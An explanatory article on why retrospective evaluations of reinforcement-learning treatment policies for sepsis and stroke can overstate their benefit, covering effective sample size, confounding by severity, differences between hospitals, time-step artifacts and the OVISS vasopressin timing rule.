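Suppose the agent always recommends the same dose and doctors choose that dose half the time. After ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 has received the recommended dose every time. That patient has a weight of 1,024, and any patient whose doctors ever chose a different dose has a weight of zero. Of the 17,083 admissions used to develop the AI Clinician, about 17 would have a nonzero weight.

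The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample can be tiny even when there are few decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained agents to choose drugs for stroke patients, with two decisions per patient. Some of the drug combinations were rare, and the effective sample was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. If 15% of patients died, an estimate of the death rate from 94 patients would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points using all 44,894.

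*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four versions of importance sampling on sepsis records and concluded that all of them were unreliable for this problem. *Smart Imitator* (2025) compares seven trained sepsis policies, and its results show how confusing the estimates can be. The table lists four of these policies, including the paper's own, SI-S2.

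| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.4% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.0% |
| ACIL | 545 | 0.83 | 17.3% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.8% |
| SI-S2 | 860 | 20.40 | 11.9% |

D3QN and ACIL have much lower estimated reward than the clinicians, but also lower estimated mortality. The same is true of two of the policies left out of the table. At least one of these measures must therefore be a poor guide to whether the policies are better than clinicians.

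The weighted sample can also contain too many patients who were never in much danger, because an agent and a doctor agree most easily about someone who is stable and needs no treatment. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) warn in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* that even a policy of never treating critical patients can score well. This can happen because the untreated patients in the records are mostly those whose doctors saw no need for treatment.

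Fitted Q-evaluation trains a separate model to predict the total reward from following the agent's policy, starting from each patient's state. It uses more of the data because it doesn't have to match whole courses of treatment, but the model must extrapolate to treatments that doctors rarely gave, and any bias in the records carries over into its predictions. It is still better than relying on the agent's own predictions of its reward, which in Rhee's experiments were 5 to 131 times as optimistic.

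### The AI Clinician at other hospitals

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on a second database with 79,073 admissions to 128 US hospitals. They had built 500 versions of the agent and chosen one using a separate part of the first database, without using the second. On the scale from −100 to +100, the agent's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on the second database, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The agent would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. On average, it also recommended less fluid than the doctors gave.

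The size of this gain is a reason for doubt. Each extra survivor per 100 patients adds 2 points, so a gain of 27.6 points means about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the discount that such methods apply to later rewards. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. The agent would have had to prevent most of those deaths by adjusting the doses of two existing treatments, even though Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years.

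Patients who received roughly the recommended doses also had the lowest mortality, and mortality rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. Differences in how sick the patients were could produce the same pattern, so it may not be independent support for the recommendations. The gap between the doses given and recommended is large only if the doctor gave a lot or the agent recommended a lot, and both are more likely when a patient is very ill. A stable patient who gets no vasopressor, and for whom the agent recommends none, has a gap of zero. Mortality would then be lowest at zero even if the dose made no difference.

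In 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique that examined the treatment the agent recommended for individual patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied with further details of their method. The dispute is hard to settle with more of the same data, because doctors in the second database presumably also gave more treatment to sicker patients. If $V$ is a policy's true value at a hospital and $b$ is the error in its estimate, the estimated drop between hospitals A and B is

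$$\hat V_A - \hat V_B = (V_A - V_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

When doctors at both hospitals share a habit, the errors in the two estimates can be similar and cancel out in the comparison. The estimates will then agree even if both are far too high, so a successful transfer test would be weak evidence that the policy is good.

Later tests have similar weaknesses. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (2023) used 1,500 patients from the second database, chosen because they had fewer missing values. Its agent had an estimated survival rate of 95.83%, and the four simpler agents in the comparison all exceeded 93%. These figures are hard to interpret because 16.4% of the patients in the much larger sample died. Patients with more complete records may differ in how ill they were or how closely staff watched them, so selecting them could have made the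 new hospitals look easier than they are.

### A gain that shrank after adjusting for severity

Rhee's stroke study shows one way to look for this kind of error. It used records from 20 hospitals in South Korea, and the agent chose among six drug combinations, most of them meant to prevent another clot. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 to 6. The agent scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors by fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.048), and 0.0101 higher with an added penalty for patients who got worse in the first few days (p = 0.0002).

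Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment and based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted results.

| Reward | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Three months, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0025 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | −0.0004 |

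None of the adjusted figures differs significantly from zero. In principle, the adjustment should not have changed the gap between the two policies, because subtracting a number fixed before treatment changes the true value of both by the same amount. But the gap shrank, which suggests that the original estimates had not fully accounted for how ill the patients were at the start.

The comparison is imperfect because the standard three-month reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which the adjusted reward left out. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could also remove up to 27% of a real benefit. But even the unadjusted gain of 0.0101 amounts to only 0.06 points of disability, while the smallest difference that matters to patients is about 1 point.

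At first, the agent's apparent advantage was larger at hospitals whose doctors agreed with it less, with a correlation of −0.50 between agreement and advantage across the 20 sites. A health service could have taken this as evidence that those hospitals needed the agent most, but with the fully adjusted reward, the correlation was only −0.03.

### What changes between hospitals

A policy's estimated score can rise or fall at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as differences in how hospitals record diagnoses and outcomes. The AI Clinician's second database did not include deaths within 90 days, so Komorowski and colleagues used deaths in hospital instead. In the first database, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days but only 11.3% died in hospital, so using hospital deaths would raise the same patients' average reward from about 62 to 77 without any change in their care.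 The two databases also used slightly different criteria for sepsis.

The mix of patients also affects a policy's mortality rate. Suppose 10% of mildly ill patients and 40% of severely ill patients die under a policy at every hospital. Its mortality rate will be 16% at a hospital where a fifth of patients are severely ill and 25% at one where half are, even though the policy is no worse at the second hospital. A healthier mix of patients at the second hospital could instead hide a real decline in the policy's performance.

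Measurement frequency is harder to deal with, because researchers often erase it before training. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had converted irregular records into regular time steps. The usual step in sepsis research is four hours (Sun and Tang, 2025, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at one o'clock and a nurse increases the insulin at two. If both fall in the same step, the processed record can make the insulin increase appear to come first and cause the rise. Frost and colleagues found such reversals in more than 70% of the cases where a measurement and the adjustment that followed it fell in the same step.

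They then measured the consequences with 30 simulated diabetes patients, so they could compare estimated and actual results. The training data came from an agent that simulated a competent doctor making decisions at irregular times. Agents that learned from four-hour steps did worse than this simulated doctor and up to 60% worse than agents that learned from the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the processed records did not detect the problem and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as agents trained on time-binned records achieved.

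Retrospective evaluation clearly hid a failure here, though the simulator is simpler than a real hospital and its decision times did not depend on the patient's condition. Shorter steps represent care more faithfully, but they make importance sampling harder. If the agent and doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, they agree throughout a 72-hour stay for 15% of patients with four-hour steps and 0.05% with one-hour steps. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 24-hour steps for an agent trained on one US database and tested on another. Long steps leave fewer chances to disagree, but the condition of a patient with sepsis can change a great deal in a day.

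Moving a policy from intensive care to the emergency department combines several of these changes. Patients in intensive care have usually had some treatment already, and staff take measurements more often. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, avoided part of this mismatch by training a policy on records that began when patients arrived at 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Researchers could test whether an intensive-care policy transfers by comparing it with a policy trained on such early records, evaluating both on records of that kind.

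| Difference | How it can cause a drop | How it can hide a drop | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | The agent misreads diagnoses or doses | The new hospital counts fewer deaths | Use the same definitions and outcome at both hospitals |
| Measurement frequency | The agent receives old or missing values | Both sets of records go through the same processing | Keep the original timings, or remove measurements at the first hospital and test again |
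| Case mix | More patients are severely ill | Fewer patients are severely ill | Compare patients of similar severity |
| Local practice | Few doctors act as the agent would, so the estimate is mostly noise | Doctors at both hospitals treat sicker patients more | Report the effective sample size and score a policy of no treatment |

An easy way to check an evaluation is to score a policy of no treatment. If that policy scores as well as the doctors, as it did for Liu and colleagues, the evaluation is probably biased and its score for the agent deserves little trust. Researchers can also examine the agent's recommendations directly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes "counterfactual clinical audits" because the standard measures mainly check whether an agent imitates doctors. In one such audit, researchers might lower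 the blood pressure in a patient's record, leave everything else the same, and see whether the agent responds sensibly.

### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study, OVISS, concerns when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors often add when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, is not enough. Kalimouttou and colleagues, who published the study in *JAMA* in 2025, learned a rule for this decision from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested the rule on other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

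The rule generally started vasopressin earlier than doctors did. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that the median norepinephrine dose when vasopressin was started was 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute under the rule and 0.37 in practice. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule would, and the results from the other hospitals were consistent with this.

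The wide range of hospitals makes it less likely that the result depends on the quirks of one site. But all the hospitals were in one country, and doctors at any of them may start vasopressin for reasons missing from the records. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, compares the result with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials found a 5% relative reduction in deaths, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, 19% lower odds of death correspond to a relative reduction of about 12%, close to the largest reduction in that interval. The guide calls the benefit "above expectations, warranting caution", but adds that some earlier studies support the idea that timing matters. The trials mostly tested whether to give the drug rather than when, so better timing could bring a larger benefit.

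A randomized trial can break the link between severity and treatment that the agents learn from. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it when the dose reaches 0.4. The strategy assigned to a patient depends on where and when treatment begins rather than on how ill the patient looks, although doctors can depart from it. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

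This trial will help show whether starting early saves lives, but it compares two fixed thresholds and does not test the OVISS rule, which adapts to each patient. A direct test would assign some hospitals to use the rule and others to continue as usual. Such tests are rare. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested their agents prospectively on people, two used simulators, and 45 relied entirely on past records. The MedAgentBench experiments with language-model agents are not such tests either, because they changed the harness but kept the same patients and questions.
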